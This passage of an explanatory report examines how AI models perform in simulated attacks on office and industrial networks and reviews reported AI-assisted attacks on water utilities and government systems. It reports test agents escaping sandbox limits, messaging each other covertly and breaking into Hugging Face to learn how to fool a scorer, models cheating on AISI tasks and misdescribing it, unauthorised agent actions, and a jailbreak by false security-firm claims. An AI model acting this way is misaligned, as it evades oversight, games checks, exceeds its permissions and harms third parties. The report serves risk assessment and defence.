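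Open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones, though the gap can shrink quickly. The best open-weight models are Chinese. In one update of Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index*, the top Chinese score for carrying out attacks rose from 47 to 70. The best American model scored 86.

Meserole attributes part of the danger to distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The new model can gain much of the stronger model's ability without its safeguards, and if the developer releases it openly, anyone can use it. The companies that support Meserole's organisation have a commercial interest in stopping rivals from distilling their models, but the security concern doesn't depend on their motives.

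An attacker may not need the best model. Researchers at the University of Toronto built a self-spreading program around an open-weight model from 2025, according to CBINEWS. In a test network, the program found known flaws and badly configured systems and moved between machines. Chris Inglis, a former US national cyber director, concluded that people should worry less about the newest models than about those already on the market.

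Other software can partly make up for a model's weaknesses. According to ExecutiveBiz, Booz Allen argued that less advanced models can still do real harm once someone gives them tools, memory and freedom to act. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that the firm's ranking of models changed after it added a cheap piece of attack software to a low-ranked one. Restricting a few leading models would therefore not stop less advanced ones from becoming more dangerous.

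Open-weight models also raise the baseline for measuring uplift. Suppose a novice has a 1 per cent chance of success with older tools, 3 per cent with a free model and 4 per cent with a new commercial one. The company could correctly say that its product adds only one percentage point to what is already available, but AI as a whole would have quadrupled the novice's chance. Each release in a series could look fairly harmless by this standard while the total risk kept rising.

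### An attack that nobody ordered

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, although no person had told them to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the attack began with a test of its own models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. It wanted each agent to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden code as proof. The agents were not supposed to have internet access or contact with one another.

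Many of the tasks were impossible. Agents that could not solve them discovered they could leave each other messages in a shared software store, and they found a way onto the internet. They then used login credentials people had left exposed online, and previously unknown flaws, to enter Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

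METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best account of the scale and motive. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research to examine the agents' messages and written reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack. Some coordinated the work, and others specialised in parts of it.

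METR looked at the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60 per cent were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, and roughly 30 per cent were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden codes, but they expected the scorer to reject a code obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for a way to deceive it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the break-in could not have improved their scores.

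These findings have limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, because there were far too many for them to read. They didn't have time to check the classification of motives in detail. OpenAI also set the period they could investigate, which left out earlier activity and the agents' later intrusion into the company's own systems.

Hugging Face is an online platform, so the incident is weak evidence about whether agents could damage a pump or a generator. But it shows that an attack can happen without any person intending it. The fear of retaliation that restrains states and the need for payment that restrains criminals had no effect here. Some agents took part even after noting in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised.

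However, the agents chose Hugging Face because it might hold information about their test. A waterworks would rarely have such information, and an agent with no interest in causing damage would be unlikely to carry out a long, precise attack on machinery. Agents would more plausibly disrupt industrial equipment by accident while looking for information or computing power.

The incident also depended on unusual conditions. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, some for days, which few attackers could afford at present. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff missed chances to intervene. On 27 June an alert led them to the agents' message board, but they decided to let the test continue. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* (2026) emphasizes such failures and warns against inflated claims about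 AI.

OpenAI later found that the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT could make its models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test. This supports Recorded Future's reading, but is less reassuring about models that attackers run themselves without those controls. This was not the only such case. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed in its *Incident Report* that agents in one of its own tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. METR had already documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

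### Faster attacks or a different kind of risk?

Many security specialists think AI mainly speeds up methods that attackers already use. Virtualization Review found that attackers still rely on deceptive messages, stolen passwords and badly configured systems. CISA has published a guide to AI systems that break into networks at machine speed. Industrial Cyber Brief's *CISA warns AI hacking frameworks are speeding up attacks* (2026) notes that these systems also target known flaws and weak configurations. If this view is right, familiar precautions such as patching and closing unnecessary connections should still work.

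OpenAI's technical report advises defenders to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction, or that attackers can follow only as many leads as their staff can handle. Agents can pursue several routes at once, share what they find and combine weaknesses that look minor on their own. But the report also concedes that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions".

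The two views are compatible, because a faster version of an old method can have a very different result. A utility that takes 30 days to patch its office computers is safe from a new flaw if attackers need 60 days to exploit it. If they need 10, the utility is exposed for 20 days. Scale can have a similar effect. Neighbouring utilities might lend engineers to one town whose water system has failed, but they could not help 50 towns at once.

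Speed and scale therefore help attackers most where a defence depends on attackers being slow or few. They help much less against physical protections such as a mechanical valve that opens when the pressure gets too high, which works the same way regardless of how many attackers there are or how fast they act.

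## How well do AI systems do in tests of attacks on industrial systems?

In May 2026 an AI model completed a simulated attack on an industrial system for the first time in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), succeeding in three of ten attempts. The best models released by February had completed fewer than two of the attack's seven steps on average. But the simulation had no defenders, so the result is better evidence of how fast these models are improving than of what they could do to a working plant.

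### How a cyber range works

A cyber range is a simulated network on which people can test attack and defence safely. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that AISI's experts build a range from simulated computers and services, leaving security flaws in them so that exploiting one opens the way to the next. An AI agent starts with access to the network, as if an intruder had already got in, and receives a goal such as taking over the whole network. It then works alone, trying something, reading the result and deciding what to do next, until it reaches the goal or uses up its budget.

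Testers divide the attack into steps, from first exploring the network to taking control of it, and count how many the agent completes. AISI's The Last Ones range simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines and has 32 steps. Its Cooling Tower range simulates an industrial control system and has seven.

Some steps take more work than others. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that the later steps on The Last Ones take longer and need more specialist knowledge. In one attempt, a model completed 22 of the 32 steps (69 per cent), which AISI estimated would take a human expert about six of the 14 hours needed for the whole range (43 per cent). AISI has since raised its estimate for the whole range to 20 hours, so the human times are rough too.

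AISI also sets shorter tasks that test one skill at a time. Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved 73 per cent of the expert-level tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. No model could solve any of them before April 2025. A range is harder because the agent must combine many skills, and failing at one step can end the attack.

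### More computing, more steps

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. AISI limited the number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, that a model could read and write in each attempt. With 10 million tokens, the oldest model, GPT-4o, completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, while Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. Each generation did better than the one before with the same token limit.

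Larger budgets also helped. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the number of completed steps by up to 59 per cent. The relationship was roughly:

Average steps = a + b × log₁₀(tokens)

Here a and b are constants for each model, and every tenfold increase in tokens adds b steps. Opus 4.6 averaged about 16 steps with 100 million tokens, so its b was about 6. AISI saw no sign of the gains levelling off, but they must eventually, because the range has only 32 steps.

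A 100-million-token attempt with Opus 4.6 cost about $85. AISI pointed out that using a larger token budget takes no technical skill, so an attacker with money but little expertise could buy part of the improvement.

The same study found much weaker results on the industrial range, Cooling Tower. The most recent models averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 of its seven steps, and no attempt got past the third step. This was still an improvement on earlier models, which had not completed any steps reliably.

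Mythos Preview also failed to finish Cooling Tower when AISI first tested it in April, but got stuck in the parts of the range that represent ordinary office technology. AISI therefore warned that the failure did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking operational technology.

### The first finished industrial attack

In April, Mythos Preview finished the corporate range in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. By May, Anthropic had a newer version that finished the corporate range in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

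Because the model made only ten attempts and succeeded in three, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 11 and 60 per cent. Even about 11 per cent would be a large change for a model that had never finished the range before.

The industrial attack still seems to have been harder, step for step. If the steps in a range were equally difficult and independent of each other, then:

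Chance of finishing = (chance of success at each step)^(number of steps)

Finishing seven steps in 30 per cent of attempts would imply about an 84 per cent chance of success at each step, compared with about 98 per cent for finishing 32 steps in 60 per cent of attempts. The comparison is rough because each step on Cooling Tower may cover more work.

A 30 per cent success rate is also more useful to an attacker who can keep trying, because three independent attempts would succeed at least once about 66 per cent of the time. A failed attempt in a test range wastes only time and money, but a failure in a working plant might end the attack.

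AI models improved at cyber tasks faster than AISI forecast. AISI measures progress by how long a human would need to do the tasks that models can complete with 80 per cent reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this time was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the faster trend predicted. It was unclear whether they marked a new trend or a single jump.

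### A harder office network

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower contain deliberate flaws, so an attack is always possible. For a harder test, AISI and the security company SpecterOps built Zero Energy, a range with no planted route in. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security. Despite its name, Zero Energy represents the office network of a fictional research company, not a power company.

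On 1 December 2026, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported results for three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every attempt they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

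AISI gave the agents only a goal. The agents worked out how to reach it by forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools. AISI had not seen agents do this in its earlier ranges. This weakens the objection that a model in a range test is just following clues left for it.

The simulated network was still easier to attack than it should have been. A configuration mistake let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer systems. Some standard Windows protections were switched off because they didn't work well in the simulation. The network had automated protection on its computers, but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. It was also small and had no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks.

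Irregular, a company that tests AI models for their developers, reached a more cautious conclusion about one of the same models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but never succeeded in attacking fully hardened ones. The two results need not conflict, because the testers may have defined "hardened" differently.

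Zero Energy provides evidence about the first half of an attack on an industrial plant, in which the attacker gets through the office network. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck at that stage on Cooling Tower. The newer OpenAI models would probably get past it more often, but a test on an office network can't show whether they could then misuse the machinery.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

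AISI's first public comparison of open-weight and closed models found that the best open ones trailed by four to seven months on its cyber tests, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, reached about step 11 of The Last Ones range on average, roughly as far as a closed model from November 2025. AISI has only a few ranges, so it considers them weaker evidence about the gap than its short tasks.

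Within weeks, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the next leading open-weight model, Kimi K3, on 16 July and planned to publish its parameters by 27 July. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it together for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). TechInformed reports that it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models. Kimi K3 got slightly further than Opus 4.6 had five months earlier.

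Open-weight models can also be very cheap. AISI estimated that an attempt with 100 million tokens would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a less capable Chinese model. A low price partly makes up for a low success rate if the attacker can tolerate failed attempts, but it doesn't help with a step that the model can never complete.

### Planning an attack on a plant

Frenos, a company that sells security testing for industrial systems, tested whether AI models could plan an attack on a plant. Its researchers gave ten models information about possible targets, such as the software that monitors water treatment, and asked them to work out the steps to a particular objective. They ran nearly 17,000 tests and requested a complete attack plan in 2,520 of them (Sabin, October 2026).

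Three models produced a successful plan in about 90 per cent of attempts. Three others that Frenos considered frontier models did so in only 17.9 to 31.9 per cent. The best foreign open-weight model scored 36.2 per cent, higher than those three, and the best American open-weight model scored 5.2 per cent.

This ranking is hard to interpret because Frenos did not name the models. A highly capable model might have scored badly because it refused to help, knew little about industrial systems, or worked poorly with the researchers' software. The reason matters for safety because, if the model refused, an attacker who got around its safeguards might get much better plans from it. Frenos also benefits commercially when infrastructure companies worry about AI, which is another reason to want results that outsiders can check.

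The models only had to plan attacks. They did not have to carry out their plans, stay hidden or deal with equipment that behaved unexpectedly. Frenos also supplied the information about the target, which a real attacker would first have to steal or work out. The study is evidence that some models can supply much of the specialist knowledge that attackers used to lack, but it provides little evidence of how many of the plans would work.

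### Tests on industrial equipment

Other researchers have used real industrial devices. *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* (Kovacs, September 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at the security company Forescout used Claude to adapt an existing attack on one programmable logic controller to a different model from the same manufacturer. The work took hours, cost hundreds of dollars, and left the controller permanently disabled. Water utilities use such controllers, according to *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026).

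The experiment supports the idea that AI could adapt an attack to different sites, but the result can be crude. A broken controller might satisfy an attacker who only wants to stop a pump, but it would be useless to one who wants to run the pump harmfully while the operators' screens look normal, as Stuxnet's creators did with centrifuges. An attacker practising on their own equipment would also have to buy another controller after each such failure.

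Booz Allen, which sells cyber defence, reported more success in its industrial laboratory. Its AI agents met every objective in eight scenarios, according to Townsend. In one, they got from the edge of the network to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes, and they moved physical equipment within minutes. But moving equipment is easier than damaging it, which may also require defeating the safety systems.

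An earlier experiment, in summer 2025, used a much weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, had it imitate attacks on a realistic simulation of a water treatment plant to help defenders practise. They estimated that Claude could reconstruct an attack in three hours instead of several weeks, according to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*. When one of its tools failed, Claude found another known method and continued. However, the laboratory's staff had built those tools in advance, so part of the speed came from human experts.

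### Why test scores may overstate the danger

In most of these tests, nobody defends the system, which is the biggest difference from a real attack. In the ranges that AISI used up to mid-2026, an agent could set off any number of alarms without being stopped. A real security team might disconnect the affected computers after the first alarm.

Models still seem to be worse at avoiding detection than at breaking in. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model scored 52 per cent on avoiding detection, and the older one scored 51. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, found that agents under pressure from defences left warning signs, and that their results varied a lot from run to run. It tested models available by June 2026, so newer ones may be more consistent.

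A simulated plant is also simpler than a real one. It can't include every undocumented repair or faulty sensor, and a range for testing attacks needs only the equipment on the attacker's route. Models also depend on being able to try things out. When the security company XBOW tested Mythos Preview, taking away access to a running system reduced the model's performance more than taking away the program's source code, even when the flaw was entirely in the code. An agent can experiment freely on a range, but an attacker inside a waterworks has to experiment on the working plant.

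Testers often switch safeguards off to measure the most a model can do. Zero Energy's results therefore don't show what an ordinary customer could get from GPT-6.2 Astra. They are a better guide to what attackers could do if they stole a model, got around its safeguards, or used a future open-weight model of similar ability. Safeguards hardly affected AISI's tests of recent open-weight models.

Models can also score points by cheating. In July 2026 AISI examined five models on tasks in which they had to find hidden text by exploiting a simulated system. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives these rates:

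| Model | Attempts with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

AISI had not asked the models to cheat. It defined cheating as any shortcut or forbidden action, such as searching the internet for the answer or attacking the computers that ran the test, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. The true rates may be higher, because AISI used another AI model to look for cheating and it may have missed some. When asked, the models described what they had done as wrong in fewer than half of the cases, so asking them did not reliably reveal cheating.

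Cheating at these rates could inflate a score but probably can't explain the progress since 2024. If a model succeeded in 60 per cent of attempts and cheated in 14 per cent, it would have succeeded without cheating in 46 per cent, even if every attempt with cheating counted as a success. But the rates come from AISI's short tasks, and cheating may be more or less common in its ranges.

AISI disclosed in an incident report that agents had taken unauthorised actions during a range test in late July. It had given the agents internet access so that they could find tools as a real attacker would, but had not said how they could use it. OpenAI (2026) reports that AISI found 19 events in which agents went beyond the test, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI judged that GPT-5.6 Sol's actions were unnecessary for the task. The Hugging Face break-in earlier that month had also started with agents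 looking for a way to pass a test.

### Why they may understate it

Other features of the tests lower scores. A model's score depends partly on its harness, the software that gives it tools, stores its notes and feeds results back to it. Frenos used a fairly simple harness, and its co-founder Harry Thomas thinks a better one could have improved the scores. AISI thinks the same about Zero Energy, where a larger budget or a person steering the agent might also have helped.

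Cheap attack software can greatly improve a model's results. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only Claude Mythos could break into a live network at first, but the software then let other models catch up. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk". The firm has a product to sell, but its ranking is good evidence for this claim.

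These tests mostly measure what an agent can do by itself, but many real attackers would work alongside one. An expert might help the agent when it got stuck, so together they could succeed at attacks that neither could complete alone. AISI did not measure how much GPT-6.2 Astra could help a person.

Stormbreaker, a tool from the US Department of Energy, could make such tests more informative. It lets researchers change one thing at a time, such as the model's tools or instructions, and measure the effect. It can also make a scenario harder until the model fails, which a fixed range can't do. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy, so a better model could be faster or cheaper there but could not score higher.

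## Have attackers already used AI against infrastructure?

Attackers have already used AI against infrastructure, but mostly in office networks. In January 2026, an attacker used AI to explore the network of a Mexican water utility, then tried and failed to reach its industrial equipment. In August, five US agencies warned that attackers had used AI to write scripts aimed at industrial controllers. Attacks that summer disrupted water supplies in several US states and reportedly led to a four-day shutdown at a British power plant, but no public evidence links AI to any specific one of these attacks.

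In the table, "confirmed" means that investigators or an AI company examined the attacker's files or activity and described what the AI did. "Reported" means that a credible body says attackers used AI but has not published its evidence. "Unproven" means that AI may have helped, but no public evidence shows that it did. The last column shows how far the attackers got: reconnaissance (looking for weaknesses from outside), the office network, the control system or a physical effect.

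| Case | Use of AI | How far the attack got |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025 | Confirmed | Office networks |
| Monterrey water utility, January 2026 | Confirmed | Office network; attempt on the control system failed |
| Taiwan, July 2026 | Confirmed | Government office networks; only reconnaissance of energy companies |
| Siemens controllers, August 2026 | Reported | Control systems, apparently |
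| US water utilities, summer 2026 | Unproven | Physical effect |
| UK power plant, summer 2026 | Unproven | Physical effect, according to one newspaper |

### Spying with an AI agent

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic judged that the Chinese state sponsored the group, according to Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*. The group got around Claude's safeguards by claiming to work for a legitimate security firm (Taipei Times, 2025).

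Guru and colleagues report that people in the group set the goals and Claude did most of the hacking. It explored networks, broke into a server, collected login details and used them to go further into the victim's systems. It changed its approach when it met unfamiliar technology. At the end, people directed the download of the stolen data.

Guru and colleagues report that the group broke into "critical infrastructure targets" in several countries, but they don't name the sectors. The stolen files they describe were business records and internal design documents, which fits spying on office networks. Nothing in their account suggests that the group tried to reach industrial equipment.

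Guru and colleagues gave this group the highest possible risk score, 100, although it used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk users. It stood out because it had built software around Claude that let the model carry out one stage of an attack after another without waiting for instructions.

Few of the other banned accounts in their analysis worked like this. Only 2.8 per cent of the 13,873 actions they recorded were classed as disrupting or destroying a victim's systems. Over the year, though, users moved slightly towards work inside networks. Attempts to find accounts on a victim's system rose by 8.9 per cent from the first half to the second, while development of malware and other tools fell by 12 per cent.

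These figures provide little information about attacks on industrial equipment such as pumps and valves. Guru and colleagues sorted the actions using a standard catalogue of hacking techniques, and they seem to have used the editions for office computers and phones, not the separate edition for industrial control systems. The analysis also covers only Claude users whom Anthropic caught.

### The Monterrey water utility

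The clearest case of AI leading an attacker towards industrial equipment comes from Monterrey, Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker stole large amounts of data from several Mexican government organisations. Gambit Security recovered much of the attacker's material and asked Dragos to study the part about the city's water and drainage utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 of the recovered items, most of them malicious scripts written by AI.

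After getting into the utility's office network in January, the attacker told Claude to explore it. Claude did most of the technical work, while OpenAI's GPT models analysed the stolen data and wrote up the results in Spanish. Claude wrote a 17,000-line program for the work inside the network and kept improving it when something failed. Dragos estimated that AI had cut the time to develop such tools from days or weeks to hours.

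During this search Claude found a server that connects the utility's industrial equipment to its office network. Staff can use the server's software to monitor and control the equipment. The attacker had not told Claude to look for industrial systems, and had shown no earlier interest in them or real knowledge of them. Claude identified the server as a way towards the industrial equipment and marked it as a valuable target. It then read the manufacturer's documentation and tried to guess the password. Every attempt failed, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker got into the industrial systems another way.

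This case supports the argument that AI can supply industrial knowledge to people who lack it. Without Claude, the attacker might have copied the utility's files and left without noticing the server. That isn't certain, because a curious person could have looked up the software's name online, and a hacker with industrial experience would have recognized it.

The attempt was also stopped by a password, so it provides no evidence about whether Claude could have completed the harder steps that would have followed, such as working out which commands would disrupt the water supply and which would only set off an alarm. AI agents have moved equipment in a laboratory, but Claude did not get far enough in Monterrey to attempt this.

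Dragos concludes that the AI models used familiar methods and added no new ability to attack industrial equipment, but made that equipment easier to notice for an intruder already in the office network. Dragos also says it has not seen AI autonomously disrupt infrastructure in the real attacks it investigates. The company sells protection for industrial systems and would profit from more alarm, which makes its caution more convincing.

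### The agents in Taiwan

In August 2026 the Israeli security company Dream described a four-day operation in which a team of AI agents attacked an Asian government, which the Financial Times identified as Taiwan's. According to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites*, the agents compromised at least 85 government accounts and extracted more than 2,500 personnel records. They also searched published security work on their own for weaknesses that might apply to their target.

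Dream found the operation through an online archive of nearly 1,400 files that the agents had produced. It declined to share the data with Reuters, so outsiders could not check its account. But the next day, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs said in its own statement that overseas attackers had combined manual work with AI agents against government agencies in July, and that the agencies had dealt with the attacks (Blanchard and Satter, 2026, *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*).

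Several news outlets made the operation sound more dangerous to infrastructure than Dream had. CBINEWS reported that the attackers had broken into a nuclear safety regulator and at least seven energy companies, and SecurityBrief Asia wrote that they had "moved into" these organisations. Dream's own post, quoted in CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*, describes the agents as "scanning them all in parallel" for weaknesses. Scanning means checking systems for a way in, which attackers can do entirely from outside. The quoted passages do not say that the agents got into any energy company.

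Dream called the attack "near-autonomous", but Cris Thomas, a researcher at the security company Semgrep, pointed out that a capable person still had to choose the target and set the objective. Dream acknowledged that such a system takes careful design and tuning, so a novice probably could not have built it by downloading a model and asking it to attack. But a novice might be able to use it if its creators sold or published it.

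It is unclear who the creators were. CyberScoop describes them as suspected Chinese hackers, but Focus Taiwan reports that Dream named no specific group, and the ministry did not say which country the attacks came from.

Attackers may not need a state's resources either. Acronis' *BOSSAI* (November 2026) describes a lone operator whose 12 AI agents targeted hundreds of organisations and helped to steal medical data. Commercial models refused to do the hacking, though, and the weaker models used instead often made mistakes.

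### AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers

The attackers in Monterrey and Taiwan worked in office networks. On 19 August 2026, US agencies warned that other attackers were using AI directly against industrial controllers. The NSA, CISA, FBI, Department of Energy (DOE) and Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which oversees the security of US water utilities, published the warning as *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026).

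According to the advisory, attackers were looking for Siemens controllers that were exposed to the internet or poorly protected. They used AI to write scripts that exploit known weaknesses in these controllers, and disguised the scripts as ordinary monitoring software. The targets were mostly in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings. They included safety controllers, the type of device that the Triton malware infected in Saudi Arabia.

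The agencies judged that the attackers were "likely" improving their methods and learning about the sites in preparation for disrupting them later. It is unclear how far the attackers got. The advisory lists reading and changing data in controllers among their actions, which suggests that they reached working devices. But elsewhere it describes disruptive changes as a future step, and it reports no physical effect.

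It also says that AI is "dramatically reducing" the expertise and time needed to write such scripts. This is plausible, since Claude helped Forescout's researchers adapt an attack on a controller within hours, but the agencies give no measurement. They also don't say how many sites the attackers reached, name a victim or explain how they know that AI wrote the scripts. They may be keeping good evidence secret, but readers can't check their claims without it.

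The advisory doesn't name the attackers either. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* (Greig, 2026) reports that several of the agencies referred questions to the White House and the NSA, which did not reply before publication. Federal agencies had said in July that hackers linked to Iran were targeting controllers from Siemens and other manufacturers. That makes Iran an obvious suspect, but it doesn't show that those hackers wrote these scripts.

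Brian Proctor, chief executive of Frenos, told Greig that this was the first half of an operation to cause disruption, and that the second half "is cheap once the first half is done". That applies more to stopping a pump than to secretly damaging machinery, which takes much more knowledge of the plant. Even so, an attacker with access to a controller is much closer to doing harm than one who has only got into a company's office network.

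### The water and power attacks of summer 2026

The attacks with physical effects hit water utilities. On 7 April 2026, EPA (2026) and three other agencies warned that hackers linked to Iran were attacking operational technology at US organisations and had disrupted some drinking water and wastewater systems. A larger wave became public at the end of July. By 30 July the FBI and EPA knew of attacks in at least seven states, and by 4 August the total was at least 12, according to ABC News' *At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say* (2026).

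The attackers changed passwords and settings on controllers so staff could no longer monitor or run their equipment. Some utilities told the FBI about flooding and a loss of water pressure, according to Engadget's *Cyberattacks hit water facilities in seven states across the US*. Low pressure can be a health risk because untreated groundwater may seep into the pipes. In Clayton County, near Atlanta, a pump station failed overnight and officials issued a short-lived boil-water notice, according to WNYC's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*. There were also outages in New Jersey and Michigan.

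Staff at the affected utilities quickly isolated their systems, which prevented major risks to public health, according to ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants*. Some utilities had to run their equipment by hand for a sustained period, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. CISA said none of the attacks had caused significant disruption. That may be true for the country as a whole, but the disruption was probably significant for residents without safe tap water.

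According to a 22 July warning reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer, the FBI and CISA had seen Iranian hackers alter the programs in controllers so that a system could become unsafe without alerting its operators. Stuxnet also hid the damage from the control room. Hidden changes like these are potentially worse than the cruder attack of locking staff out, because people notice a lockout and can switch to manual control.

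Iran is the main suspect for the summer attacks, but the public evidence is circumstantial. In PBS's *What we know about the cyberattacks on water systems in 7 states*, former FBI official Cynthia Kaiser says she would be "shocked" if Iran were not responsible, partly because the agencies had warned about similar Iranian attacks a week earlier. *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (Musheno, 2026), an analysis for the think tank CSIS, treats the attacks as Iranian and says they took months to prepare. On 20 August, however, *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) still described Iran-linked groups only as suspects.

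Whether AI played a role is even less certain. On 17 August CBINEWS wrote that there was no evidence it had. Most victims were small utilities whose controllers could be reached from the internet and had default or weak passwords, and intruders do not need AI to get past a default password. Chris Inglis, the former national cyber director, said the attackers had used flaws that people had known about for years but not fixed.

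The Siemens advisory came out two days later and made AI involvement seem more likely. Sabin reports that the type of device it covers had played a key role in the water attacks. CPO Magazine's summary of CISA's findings says that attackers often use AI to write scripts for breaking into water systems. But neither the advisory nor these articles show that attackers used an AI-written script at a particular utility. Finding one of the advisory's scripts on a utility's controller would largely settle whether AI was involved there.

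It would still be unclear how much AI helped the attackers. A competent hacker could have attacked one of these utilities without it, so AI may have let the same people attack more of them in less time. The large number of targets fits that explanation, but ordinary scanning software could also explain it, since such software could search the internet for exposed devices long before current AI.

Even less is known about the British power plant. The Telegraph reported on 22 August that hackers backed by Iran had broken into it and that it had shut down for four days, around the time the US water attacks began. Sabin, who relays the story, adds that the attack did not affect Britain's wider power supply. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks told Sabin he had "medium confidence" that the same attackers were behind the British and American incidents.

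Mueller also said the type of plant and the devices involved were still unknown. It is therefore unclear whether the hackers switched something off or the operators stopped the plant as a precaution, as the Colonial Pipeline's owner did. None of Sabin's details about the plant involve AI.

### Why some cases go unseen and others grow in the telling

The physical harm in these cases was limited to local flooding, low water pressure, precautions such as boiling water, and one reported plant shutdown. No case has both confirmed use of AI and a confirmed physical effect. AI may not have helped anyone cause physical harm, but investigators could also have missed such a case because of how they learn about attacks.

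Evidence that attackers used AI mostly comes from the attackers' side. Gambit Security and Dream had the attackers' files, and Anthropic could see what its users asked Claude to do. Evidence of physical effects comes from the victim's side, where an engineer finds a stopped pump and a changed password. A script works the same way whether a person or a model wrote it, so investigators may not be able to tell from the damaged controller whether AI was used. To link AI to physical effects, they would need both kinds of evidence from the same attack, and they rarely get both.

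Attackers who leave their files where others can find them are unlikely to be the most careful. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on private computers leaves no records with an AI company. The public record may therefore lack attacks by skilled groups, which are the most able to cause serious damage.

Victims can miss an attack too. The manufacturer of the safety controllers at Petro Rabigh did not recognise the first shutdown as an attack, and a small waterworks could easily mistake a hacked pump for a broken one. The Siemens advisory notes that owners may not know their controllers are exposed, because an outside contractor set up the remote access. WNYC reports that the water attacks could be much more extensive than is known.

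Other pressures lead people to exaggerate the threat. Security companies gain customers when people are afraid, and reporters may treat "targeted" as if it meant "breached". The headline of SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* is a small example, because CISA had counted more than 100 exposed systems, and one utility may own several. Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted an average of 2.63 million Chinese cyberattacks a day on the island's key infrastructure in 2025. Almost all of these must have failed, so the count is little help in estimating how often attackers got in.

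Even a complete list of past damage would miss attackers who are still preparing. If the agencies are right about the Siemens scripts, the people behind them want access they can use later and have good reason to break nothing until then. A period without serious physical harm could mean either that attackers cannot cause it or that they can and are waiting.

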